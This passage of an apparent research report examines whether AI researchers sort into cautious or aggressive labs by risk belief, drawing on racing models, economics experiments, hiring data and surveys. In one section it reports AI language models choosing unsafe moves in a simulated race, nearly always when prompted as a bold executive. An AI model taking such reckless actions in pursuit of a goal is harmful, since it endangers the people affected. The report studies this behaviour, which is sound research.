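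### If labs can pause and restart

When stopping is irreversible in a model, stopping first looks more dangerous than a temporary pause would be. A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

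If the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on how the hazard rate compares with two thresholds. When the rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level with safety research won't stay level with it. When it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. Between the thresholds, either outcome is possible. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

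A firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff of an all-out race, whatever its rival does. By inference, a lab that estimates the hazard at 0.4 would abandon joint pacing even if its rival estimated it at 2. If safety research advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and that lab could have a reason to cooperate. Worried researchers at a cautious lab might therefore influence an aggressive one by speeding up safety research, as long as the aggressive lab can use their results.

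A leader that slows down alone may lose little profit. In one example where the rival races regardless, waiting for the rival to catch up before racing again reduces the leader's expected profit by about 1.5%. A profit-maximising firm would still race to avoid that loss, but a lab that gave some weight to the harm a disaster would do to others might accept it. Secrecy works differently here than in *Racing to Ruin*. If firms see a rival's progress only when it deploys a new system, a longer delay makes cheating more rewarding, and at intermediate hazards firms keep to joint pacing only if the delay is short enough.

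### How much a common rule achieves

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares what one lab can achieve by slowing down with what a rule binding every lab can. In the model, three identical labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize that the earliest lab is most likely to win, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field.

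| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same labs, if speed didn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule here is the research share that would maximise the three labs' combined payoff. It leaves out harm to everyone else.

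A lab in the race will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing lab requires another 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 more because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

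The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule depends on which change Gan makes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes labs count all the danger they create, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the shares are 69% and 20%, with an average of 44%.

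These calculations describe a scenario and don't predict how long AI development will take. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. This is partly why the contest explains so much.

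The method fails if racing carries less than about a 12% risk, because labs would then go faster than the assumed 50% even without a contest. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 10%. That figure isn't conditional on an all-out race, so it isn't directly comparable, but it shows how much the results depend on a pessimistic starting point.

### Why one lab's restraint achieves less

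If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. Most of the shortfall arises because each lab contributes only a third of the total hazard. Removing one lab entirely, with the other two unchanged, would lower the probability only to about 60%.

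The rivals' response therefore accounts for only a few percentage points, and its direction could reverse. Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab has without it and speed up if it is worth less. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times what a lab has without it.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. Gan's figures are less bleak, since a fall from 75% to 57% is large in absolute terms. But they suggest that labs wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to adopt the common rule's speed, because every lab would gain by breaking it. In a companion paper on countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds that even mutual restraint holds only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance. Computing power keeps growing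 during a pause, which shortens that time.

Open publication would also solve the problem. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger it fully shared. In Gan's model, labs would then choose the same total amount of research as under the common rule. This result requires complete and immediate publication, because even a short delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and private research brings back the contest. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the labs published, and a lab that published alone would give its rivals its findings without getting theirs.

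In Gan's model, requiring more safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe less than limiting speed does. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same share for safety, a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

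### Staff who can restrain only the cautious lab

The three labs in Gan's model are identical, so it makes no difference which one slows down. Sorting would put most of the staff who want to slow down in a lab that is already slower than its rivals. If that lab spends 10% of its computing power on capability research while the others respond freely, the probability of catastrophe is 68%. Staff who forced that share down to 0.06% would lower the probability by 11 percentage points, compared with 18 points at a lab that started at 50%.

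Their influence may lower the risk more outside the lab. In Gan's model, a common rule would lower the risk by 69 points, so complete restraint by one racing lab lowers it about as much as a 26% chance of a common rule would. On these figures, staff who could raise the chance of a common rule by more than 26 percentage points should prefer that to restraining their own lab, even if their campaign didn't slow the lab at all. The July 2026 petition for a mechanism to pace AI development was one such attempt, but there is no good estimate of how much a petition like this changes the chance of a common rule.

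Fudenberg and Koh's model of trust also suggests that worried staff are most useful where rivals doubt that a lab would stop. If rivals already think the cautious lab is 95% likely to be willing to stop, more worried staff can hardly increase their trust. If the same people joined an aggressive lab and raised rivals' estimate from 5% to 15%, trust in that lab would move from low to medium in the two-year example. But this works only if rivals can tell that the new staff have real influence over the decision to stop.

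The cautious lab's staff can still make its promises more credible. An aggressive lab that is willing to stop will stop first only if it expects the cautious lab to follow, and it may worry that the cautious lab will take the lead instead. If the cautious lab's researchers would refuse to keep racing after the aggressive lab stopped, the aggressive lab's leaders would have a reason to stop first. A commitment to stop in response matters more here than a general reputation for worrying about risk.

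## Experiments and field studies outside AI labs

No known experiment has had AI researchers choose between labs, but economists and political scientists have tested some of the behaviour the models assume among students, voters, executives and nearly all of Sweden's private-sector workers. How far their results apply to AI labs depends largely on whether an objection to tobacco or pollution resembles a belief about catastrophe.

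### The price of objectionable work

Industries that people consider immoral tend to pay more. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, had 177 Swiss university students rate industries from very moral to very immoral, then compared the ratings with about 32,600 wage reports from 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for experience, managerial duties and other characteristics, they found that wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. The economists had picked the industries themselves, so they repeated the analysis with a list from research assistants who didn't know the research question. With that list, the premium was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from 303 members of the public.

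The industries included tobacco, weapons and lending, some of which may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality. To rule these out, Schneider and colleagues set up a laboratory labour market in which only the morality of the job varied. Their 240 participants first played a game in which they could lie for money, at the expense of another person and of a donation for treating children with malaria. The economists classed 66 people who lied for gain as less concerned about morality, and the other 174 as more concerned.

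Groups of six then competed over 15 rounds for work from computerised firms. In some groups, the job was to give a stranger honest advice. In others, it was to recommend the one option that would earn the stranger nothing and deprive a child of a malaria treatment, while claiming it was the best choice. Less concerned people offered to do the dishonest job 91% of the time, and more concerned people 62%. Almost everyone offered to do the honest job, and both types were equally likely to get it. Wages for honest advice approached 2.90 Swiss francs a round, while dishonest advice paid roughly 1.5 to 3 francs more. The difference grew over time, even though people who abstained could see what the others were earning.

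Less concerned people therefore did more than their share of the work that others avoided, but they didn't do most of it. They had the dishonest job in about 76% of rounds, compared with 50% for more concerned people. If the groups offering dishonest work had the same mix of people as the whole experiment, the less concerned made up about 37% of those doing it, compared with 27.5% of participants. This shift is much smaller than in the earlier staffing example, where the less worried share of the aggressive lab's staff rose from 50% to 75%. An aggressive lab could lose many worried applicants and still employ many worried people.

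Abstaining reduced the harm, because groups offering dishonest work filled fewer than four jobs a round on average, while the others filled nearly six. A second experiment removed this reason to abstain by replacing participants who asked for too much money with computerised workers, so the same four jobs went ahead whatever the participants did. Anyone who took the harmful job had to spread a false statement about gun violence and move 0.6 francs from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, but could pay 0.2 francs to reduce the transfer to 0.4 francs.

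Someone who cared only about results should have wanted this job to limit the damage. Morally motivated people still tended to stay out, apparently because they didn't want to be involved. Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind because he thinks his work there directly reduces the risk, but that reason may persuade fewer worried researchers than one might expect. If so, an aggressive lab would miss out on some of the people who could do the most good there.

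The people who took the harmful job behaved better than Schneider and colleagues expected. They paid to reduce the harm more often than people in a comparable beneficial job paid to increase the benefit. The economists aren't sure why, but they found some evidence that higher earnings made people more willing to pay. A workforce selected for low moral concern may still take precautions that require little sacrifice.

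These experiments sort people by conscience, because the participants all knew what the harmful job would do and differed in how much they minded. AI researchers disagree about what the job will do, and this report is about sorting by those beliefs. Someone with a very strict conscience who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could see nothing wrong with working at an aggressive lab, so sorting by belief could continue without any visible pay premium. Such staff might also object strongly if new evidence changed their minds, which people who didn't care about the harm would be less likely to do.

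### Whether talent moves to employers that people admire

Employers that people admire may be able to pay less. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) used records of the Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 sectors for environmental sustainability, then compared pay in the top fifth with pay elsewhere. Their main analysis covers men, because military enlistment tests provide detailed measures of men's skills. Among otherwise similar men in the same occupation and year, those in the sectors rated most sustainable earned about 8% less. In occupations found in almost every sector, the gap was 13%.

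The wage gap was about 5% for men who worked in both kinds of sector. It was similar for those who changed sectors around the time of a mass layoff, when they were less likely to have chosen the timing. Krueger and colleagues found no sign that people in sustainable sectors worked shorter hours or that their pay later caught up. But they did not observe workers' beliefs, and inferred a preference for sustainability from the wages people accepted. The sustainability ratings also came from a fairly young, international group in 2021, four years after the wage data ended.

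*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) used a field experiment with Brazil's largest job platform to measure how much job-seekers cared about firms' environmental, social and governance practices. Applicants valued these practices at about 10% of average wages, and the preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal applicants. AI researchers are highly educated, so they may care more than most applicants about an employer's conduct, though the practices in the experiment are a poor proxy for safety at an AI lab.

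The following table compares these estimates. The laboratory premium is much larger than the others, perhaps because the harm was explicit and the sums were small.

| Comparison | Difference in pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss industries, for each standard deviation of perceived immorality | 7.4–14.8% more | Schneider and colleagues |
| Dishonest and honest advice in the laboratory | Roughly 50–100% more | Schneider and colleagues |
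| Sweden's most sustainable sectors and the rest | About 8% less | Krueger and colleagues |
| Firms with the best environmental ratings and others in the same industry | About 4% less | Krueger and colleagues |
| Value that Brazilian job-seekers put on good practices | About 10% of average wages | Colonnelli and colleagues |

Comparing firms within one industry comes closest to comparing two rival labs. If a cautious lab could pay equally able researchers 4% less, it could hire about 4% more of them for the same money. In the earlier two-lab race, the cautious lab's talent had to count about 2.3 times as much before the overall risk fell below its starting point, so a pay advantage of this size would barely affect the race. An aggressive lab could also match it cheaply.

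Krueger and colleagues also found that workers in sustainable sectors were more educated and scored higher on tests of cognitive and other skills. This supports the claim that sorting deprives an aggressive lab of talent. That loss could matter more than the pay gap if a few exceptional researchers account for much of a lab's progress. But these workers were also more likely to live in large cities, so they may have chosen their employers for reasons other than a preference for sustainability.

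People also agree fairly well on which industries pollute, but AI researchers may disagree about which lab is doing good. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and sees little danger might accept lower pay at the fastest lab, just as someone worried about risk might at a cautious one. Each lab could then hire people who share its views at lower pay, and talent would split between the two instead of moving mainly to the cautious lab.

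### Who leaves a like-minded team

Some of the best evidence on departures comes from the top of large American companies. Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2022), in *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, matched leading executives of S&P 1500 firms to voter registration records from 2008 to 2020. Single parties increasingly dominated executive teams, partly because the share of Republicans among all executives grew and partly because executives increasingly worked with others who shared their politics. Within a firm, executives whose party affiliation differed from the majority's were more likely to leave.

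This resembles the process Yudkowsky described, in which the people who fit a group least leave first. It also shows why sorting at AI labs is hard to measure. If researchers everywhere became less worried, every lab's staff would look more uniform even if nobody changed jobs because of their beliefs. To detect sorting, a study would have to compare each lab's staff with the people it could have hired.

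Party affiliation is an imperfect substitute for a risk estimate. Most business decisions have little to do with party politics, so a disagreement about whether the company's product could kill people might cause more departures than a party difference does. But party differences can create personal hostility that a technical disagreement doesn't. Stock prices also reacted worse when politically mismatched executives left than when other executives did. Investors apparently expected these departures to hurt profits, but a firm's profits could rise even as employee restraint weakened.

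Employers can make a team more uniform even when agreement has no practical use. In one of the two jobs in Leal's hiring experiment, workers had nothing to gain by shirking, so a worker's generosity shouldn't have affected the manager's earnings. The more generous managers still valued it somewhat. Managers disagreed most about workers who were very able but ungenerous. Several ranked them in their top three, while many others put them near the bottom. If AI labs hire in a similar way, a skilled researcher whose views put off one lab could be a top choice at another. Dissenters would then move between labs without being kept out of the industry.

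### Discussion among people who agree

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment that resembles two labs after sorting. Sixty-three Colorado residents met in small groups with others from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They gave their opinions privately before and after discussing affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and a treaty on global warming.

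The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities moved further apart. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. Repeated averaging could explain the agreement within groups but not the wider gap between the cities, so the experiment supports the possibility that labs actively diverge. Private answers moved too, so people weren't merely conforming in front of others.

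Political opinions may behave differently from estimates of technical risk, which new test results can contradict. The Colorado groups also met only briefly, while researchers at a lab talk for years. Any drift therefore has more time to build up, but the researchers also have more opportunities to meet people who disagree.

Discussion among people who agree doesn't always make their views more extreme. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, assigned Finns to like-minded or mixed groups to discuss immigration. Every group had a moderator, rules for fair discussion and background information. People who began with restrictive views became more permissive, even in groups where everyone had begun with such views. This suggests that a lab could limit drift toward extreme views through how it runs discussions, without hiring anyone who disagrees.

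Mixed groups can bring opposing sides closer when they have moderators and balanced briefing materials. For *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend of discussion under these conditions. Democrats and Republicans moved towards each other on many of the most divisive proposals. The study also included a control group that didn't attend. Unlike these voters, researchers from rival labs would have a commercial reason to win the argument, and they might also be unable to share the evidence behind their views.

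Together, these experiments suggest that sorting can lead to drift but doesn't make it inevitable. Lunchtime conversation at a lab is probably more like discussion in the Colorado groups than in the Finnish ones. A formal safety review, with a moderator and written evidence for both sides, could resemble the Finnish discussions if people felt free to speak.

### Position and disposition in a race

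Differences in belief would matter less if a lab's conduct depended mainly on what its rivals did. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence on this. The 340 people who completed the experiment played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The player ahead at the end won 100 points but could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

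In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose the unsafe option would each expect about 7 points, compared with 59 if both always played safe. But in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found that people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds, averaged over all risk levels.

Before the race, each player chose between gambles with real money at stake. The taste for risk they showed in those choices was almost unrelated to how often they chose the unsafe option in the race (Pham and colleagues calculate a correlation of −0.015).

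The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. In a statistical model that also included the player's position, own last move and first move, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.3. That would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. A player's own unsafe first move multiplied the odds of a later one by only about 1.2. If labs react similarly, sorting that makes one lab more aggressive could lead its rivals to cut safety too.

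The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step of a player's lead was associated with odds of an unsafe choice that were about a quarter lower, but only after a round in which both players had chosen safe. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and was not significant when players' first moves were left out (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version that ignored how these factors combine, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe, possibly because unsafe choices had put them ahead. The experimenters had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading the associations as causal.

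Neither race position nor attitudes to risk explained much of the variation in players' choices. On the experimenters' measure of fit, values of 0.2 to 0.4 are excellent. The analysis scored 0.006 when it included only the risk level, players' backgrounds and their attitudes to risk, and 0.035 when it also included previous moves and race position. Because most of the variation remained unexplained, a trait that the gambles didn't measure could still have mattered a great deal.

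A taste for gambling is also different from a risk estimate. Everyone in the experiment knew the true maximum risk, so players couldn't disagree about the danger the way labs sorted by risk belief would. A closer comparison is between groups that faced different maximum risks. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often people played unsafe. The group with a 10% maximum, which the experimenters added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression results point to more unsafe play at the lower risk, although one caption in the paper states the opposite.

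By inference, sorting that lowered an aggressive lab's risk estimate from 90% to 60% might change its conduct very little, while lowering it to 10% could have more effect. This fits the earlier two-lab race, in which changes to an already low estimate affected speed the most. But the comparison is loose because only the winner in the experiment could lose everything, so a player who expected to lose the race could play unsafe at no risk.

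Pham and colleagues also had seven AI language models play the game. Rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In a separate test, the prompt described the company's executive as having one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

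In races with three to five players, whether the prompt described a cautious or a bold executive could affect a model's choices far more than its position in the race. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option at most 3.3% of the time as a cautious executive and at least 99% of the time as a bold one, whether it was ahead or behind.

The results for people and models aren't directly comparable because the gambles measured attitudes people already had, while the models were assigned theirs in the prompts. The models also may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

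The contrast still suggests that the human experiment can tell us only so much about labs, because its players were individuals with no leader to tell them how much risk to take and no colleagues to object. An experiment on employee restraint would need to put people in teams, let them choose which team to join, and require some of them to agree before the team could make an unsafe move.

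## Records of moves between AI labs and surveys of their staff

Researchers have moved from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Anthropic much more often than in the opposite direction. Sorting by risk belief could explain this pattern, since Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but so could several other motives. The organisations that count moves don't record what the movers believe.

### Who moves where

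The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers partly to help the companies it funds recruit. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. It also found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

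SignalFire took these figures for 2023 and 2024 from people's own LinkedIn profiles. It left out Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, because it was too new. The Meta figure covers the whole company, since LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately. The report doesn't give the number of moves, so the 8 to 1 ratio could rest on dozens of people or hundreds. The retention rates also cover all employees. SignalFire (2026) later put recruitment, human resources, finance and legal staff at almost 17% of the workforce at six leading labs, but gave no new figures for moves between them.

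Press reports have repeated the 2025 figures without adding data, so they are not independent confirmation. They have also introduced errors, as when Fortune (2025) applied the 80% retention rate to people Anthropic had hired over the previous two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* applied it to people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's definition, so the figure describes a much smaller and younger Anthropic than today's.

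*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have very different reputations on safety, so worry about risk is unlikely to explain both flows.

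Zeki also compares each lab's hires with its departures. Anthropic hired 22 people for each departure in 2025, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios depend heavily on how fast a lab is growing. The third column of the table shows what each lab's ratio would be if it grew at the rate Zeki reports and lost 10% of its staff each year.

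| Lab | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure if 10% left each year | Hires per departure, according to Zeki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 16 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 11 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 4 | About 2 |

Differences in growth alone would rank the labs' ratios in the order observed, but the actual ratios are further apart than growth would predict, so Anthropic probably loses a smaller share of its staff than OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the growth rates seem to be multi-year averages, while the ratios cover shorter periods.

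When labs grow this fast, new recruits can also change the mix of beliefs at a lab more than departures do. If a lab grows by 152% in a year, at least 60% of its staff at the end of that year joined during it. The share is about half at OpenAI's growth rate and about a fifth at DeepMind's.

Many of the recruits come from outside the leading labs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, lists Google (often DeepMind), Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks as Anthropic's main sources of staff. It also lists all six for OpenAI, but nobody seems to have checked whether the people who choose Anthropic are more worried about AI risk than those who choose OpenAI.

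Data on xAI are thinner. *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* (Wayt) used LinkedIn and X to identify at least 40 former Google employees whom xAI had hired since 2023. The count does not show how many people chose a rival lab over xAI.

Counts based on news reports are less reliable still. Keenable's *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers* found 46 moves between January 2025 and August 2026. For almost the same period, the same site's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* found 68 moves, 29 of them to Meta. Journalists are more likely to report a famous researcher's move or a very large pay offer, which may be why Meta's share of both counts is so high.

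Zeki's data are also relevant to the claim that departures slow a lab down. According to Nolan, Zeki found that DeepMind had a net loss in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text), because specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of leavers but 15.6% of joiners. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number would have risen. The departures could still have weakened DeepMind if the people who left were better than their replacements, which a count of job titles can't measure.

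### Why a one-way flow doesn't prove sorting

Some of the imbalance in moves between two labs may come from their sizes. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. SignalFire's retention rates imply that about 18% of recruits leave OpenAI each year and about 11% leave Anthropic. If those rates applied to all engineers, 360 would leave OpenAI and 55 would leave Anthropic. If a tenth of each group joined the other lab, 36 people would move to Anthropic and five or six to OpenAI. The ratio would be about 6.5 to 1, even though leavers from both labs were equally likely to choose the other.

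The headcounts are invented, and this explanation works only if SignalFire's ratio compares numbers of people. If it compares the chance that any one engineer will move, the difference in size explains less. SignalFire says it expected some imbalance, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

A strong flow in one direction also needn't change the average risk estimate at either lab. If 80 people move to Anthropic for every 10 who leave it, but the movers are as worried as the colleagues they leave and join, both averages stay the same. Conversely, researchers can sort by risk belief even when equal numbers move each way, as in the earlier staffing example. Sorting depends on how the movers' beliefs differ from their colleagues', which a ratio of moves doesn't measure.

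Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that they attributed the recent departures to large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, low morale, the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Someone who leaves out of that frustration wants to work at a lab that is winning. This motive differs from wanting to work at a cautious lab, though either could lead someone to Anthropic.

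Research freedom matters too. DeepMind has tightened its publication rules and introduced a six-month embargo on some papers, while directing more of its work towards Google's Gemini models. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". SignalFire attributes Anthropic's recruiting success partly to the autonomy it gives staff and partly to engineers liking its AI model, Claude.

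Researchers also follow their colleagues to new labs. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers joined him soon afterwards. A count of moves would include all three, although the other two may have chosen Anthropic because Jumper did. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in the same week that Jumper left DeepMind.

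According to TechRepublic, Amodei was unwilling to match the salaries Meta was offering, which is the strongest hint that something other than money draws people to Anthropic. Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden, where more sustainable sectors pay less. But Anthropic's shares may have risen enough to make up the difference, and a researcher can accept less money because they like the work, whatever they think about the risk of catastrophe.

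High retention is just as ambiguous. Fortune reports that companies have used high pay and strict non-compete agreements, which restrict people from joining a rival, to keep researchers. An employee who is waiting for a non-compete to end or for shares to vest looks the same in the data as one who agrees with the lab's leaders.

### What people say about their reasons

Some researchers give safety as their reason for moving. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in 2024 after saying that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and Coxon has said he chose Anthropic because he thought it more cautious. Such statements are better evidence of motive than the direction of a move, but they come only from people who chose to speak. People who moved for money have little reason to say so, and those who left in anger may have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

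Other stated reasons for moving are unrelated to risk. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded, because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Many researchers regard this work as especially dangerous, and Weng's stated reasons for leaving Thinking Machines are not evidence that she disagrees.

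Andrea Vallone, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026. The direction of her move is consistent with sorting by risk belief, but she could also have moved to work with particular colleagues or on a particular problem. Counting the move as sorting by belief would require knowing her risk estimate and whether it affected her decision.

The departures from xAI in early 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. Two founding members, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin, had already left in 2025. People might leave a young company because of its attitude to safety, but they might also be exhausted, disagree with its owner about something else, or want to start their own company. If worry about risk drove the departures, the staff who remained should be less worried than those who left, but no published survey compares the two groups.

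### Surveys by employer and sector

No recent survey appears to give risk estimates for each lab. The closest is a small, dated survey from 2021, which asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Of roughly 117 people, 44 replied (about 38%). The average answer was about 21% among those who gave their employer as OpenAI, and 80% among five people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, and the survey didn't include Anthropic, which was new at the time.

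That gap shows how much organisations can differ even when their staff study the same danger. But the comparison is between a lab and a non-profit, and it covers only people who already worked on long-term risk, so it provides little evidence on whether engineers at two competing labs differ.

Larger surveys don't sample by employer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which samples by publication. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society, 79% of whom completed all three rounds. A category as broad as "industry" can't show whether staff at Anthropic and xAI hold different beliefs about risk.

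Field divided experts by occupation. He emailed 1,090 people and 10% responded. Fewer than 20 of the respondents worked in industry outside safety research. On the five-point scale, agreement that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI averaged 1.29 among safety researchers, 2.93 among academics and 2.71 among industry staff. But industry staff were the least inclined to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86, compared with 2.14 among safety researchers and 2.29 among academics.

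In this small sample, safety researchers differed from everyone else much more than academics differed from industry staff. The large labs employ both safety researchers and other engineers, so staff beliefs could vary more between teams than between labs. If so, a lab's average risk estimate would be a poor guide to how much restraint its employees would show. A cautious lab could have a worried safety team but also enough engineers who saw little danger to complete a risky project without that team's help.

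Two labs' risk estimates might also differ because their staff expect AI to advance at different speeds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted between May and June 2026, asked experts for the probability that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. A researcher who expects rapid progress could therefore report five times the risk that a colleague who expects slow progress does, even if they agree on how dangerous each scenario would be. When the institute set up its panel in 2025, only 20 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to compare the companies.

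Even staff who give the same probability of doom may not mean the same thing by it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If one lab's staff use 10% to mean "nobody knows" and another's use it to mean a risk they have thought through, a survey could find no difference between them, even though they would behave very differently when asked to stop a project.

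### Worried people across the labs

Williams's estimate and the July 2026 petition indicate that worried people still work at several labs. Coxon has said that senior people in the labs voice their fears privately. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die.

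Christiano's appointment is evidence against the simplest version of the sorting hypothesis, in which the most worried people avoid OpenAI. A board member can also restrain a lab in ways that an engineer can't. But one appointment is weak evidence about the thousands of people who do the work, and Christiano may have joined because he was worried and hoped to make the company safer.

These examples rule out complete sorting, but substantial partial sorting could still have happened. In the staffing example, the aggressive lab still had 25 highly worried researchers after the swap, more than enough to talk to journalists and sign petitions. If senior people at every lab are privately afraid, as Coxon's account suggests, the labs' beliefs may be closer than their public statements suggest, but fear does little to restrain anyone if it stays private.

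### How a study could measure sorting

To separate belief from other motives, a study would have to measure people's risk estimates before they move, since new recruits might adjust their estimates to justify the move. An independent body could confidentially survey doctoral students and lab employees, ask them all to estimate risk under the same stated conditions, and follow their careers for several years.

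The most informative cases would be people with offers from two labs at once. If the study recorded the pay, shares, type of work and research freedom in each offer, it could test whether people worried about AI risk chose the cautious lab more often than unworried people with similar offers. It would also need to survey rejected applicants, because a lab's managers might screen out people who disagree with them.

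Such a study would need a fairly large sample. Suppose 100 people have offers from both a cautious lab and an aggressive one, and half of them are worried about catastrophe. If 60% of the worried group and 40% of the others choose the cautious lab, the difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would require about 400 people. Enough people probably change jobs, since about 1,000 would move each year if only 5% of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data did, but persuading them to reveal their beliefs and pay would be harder.

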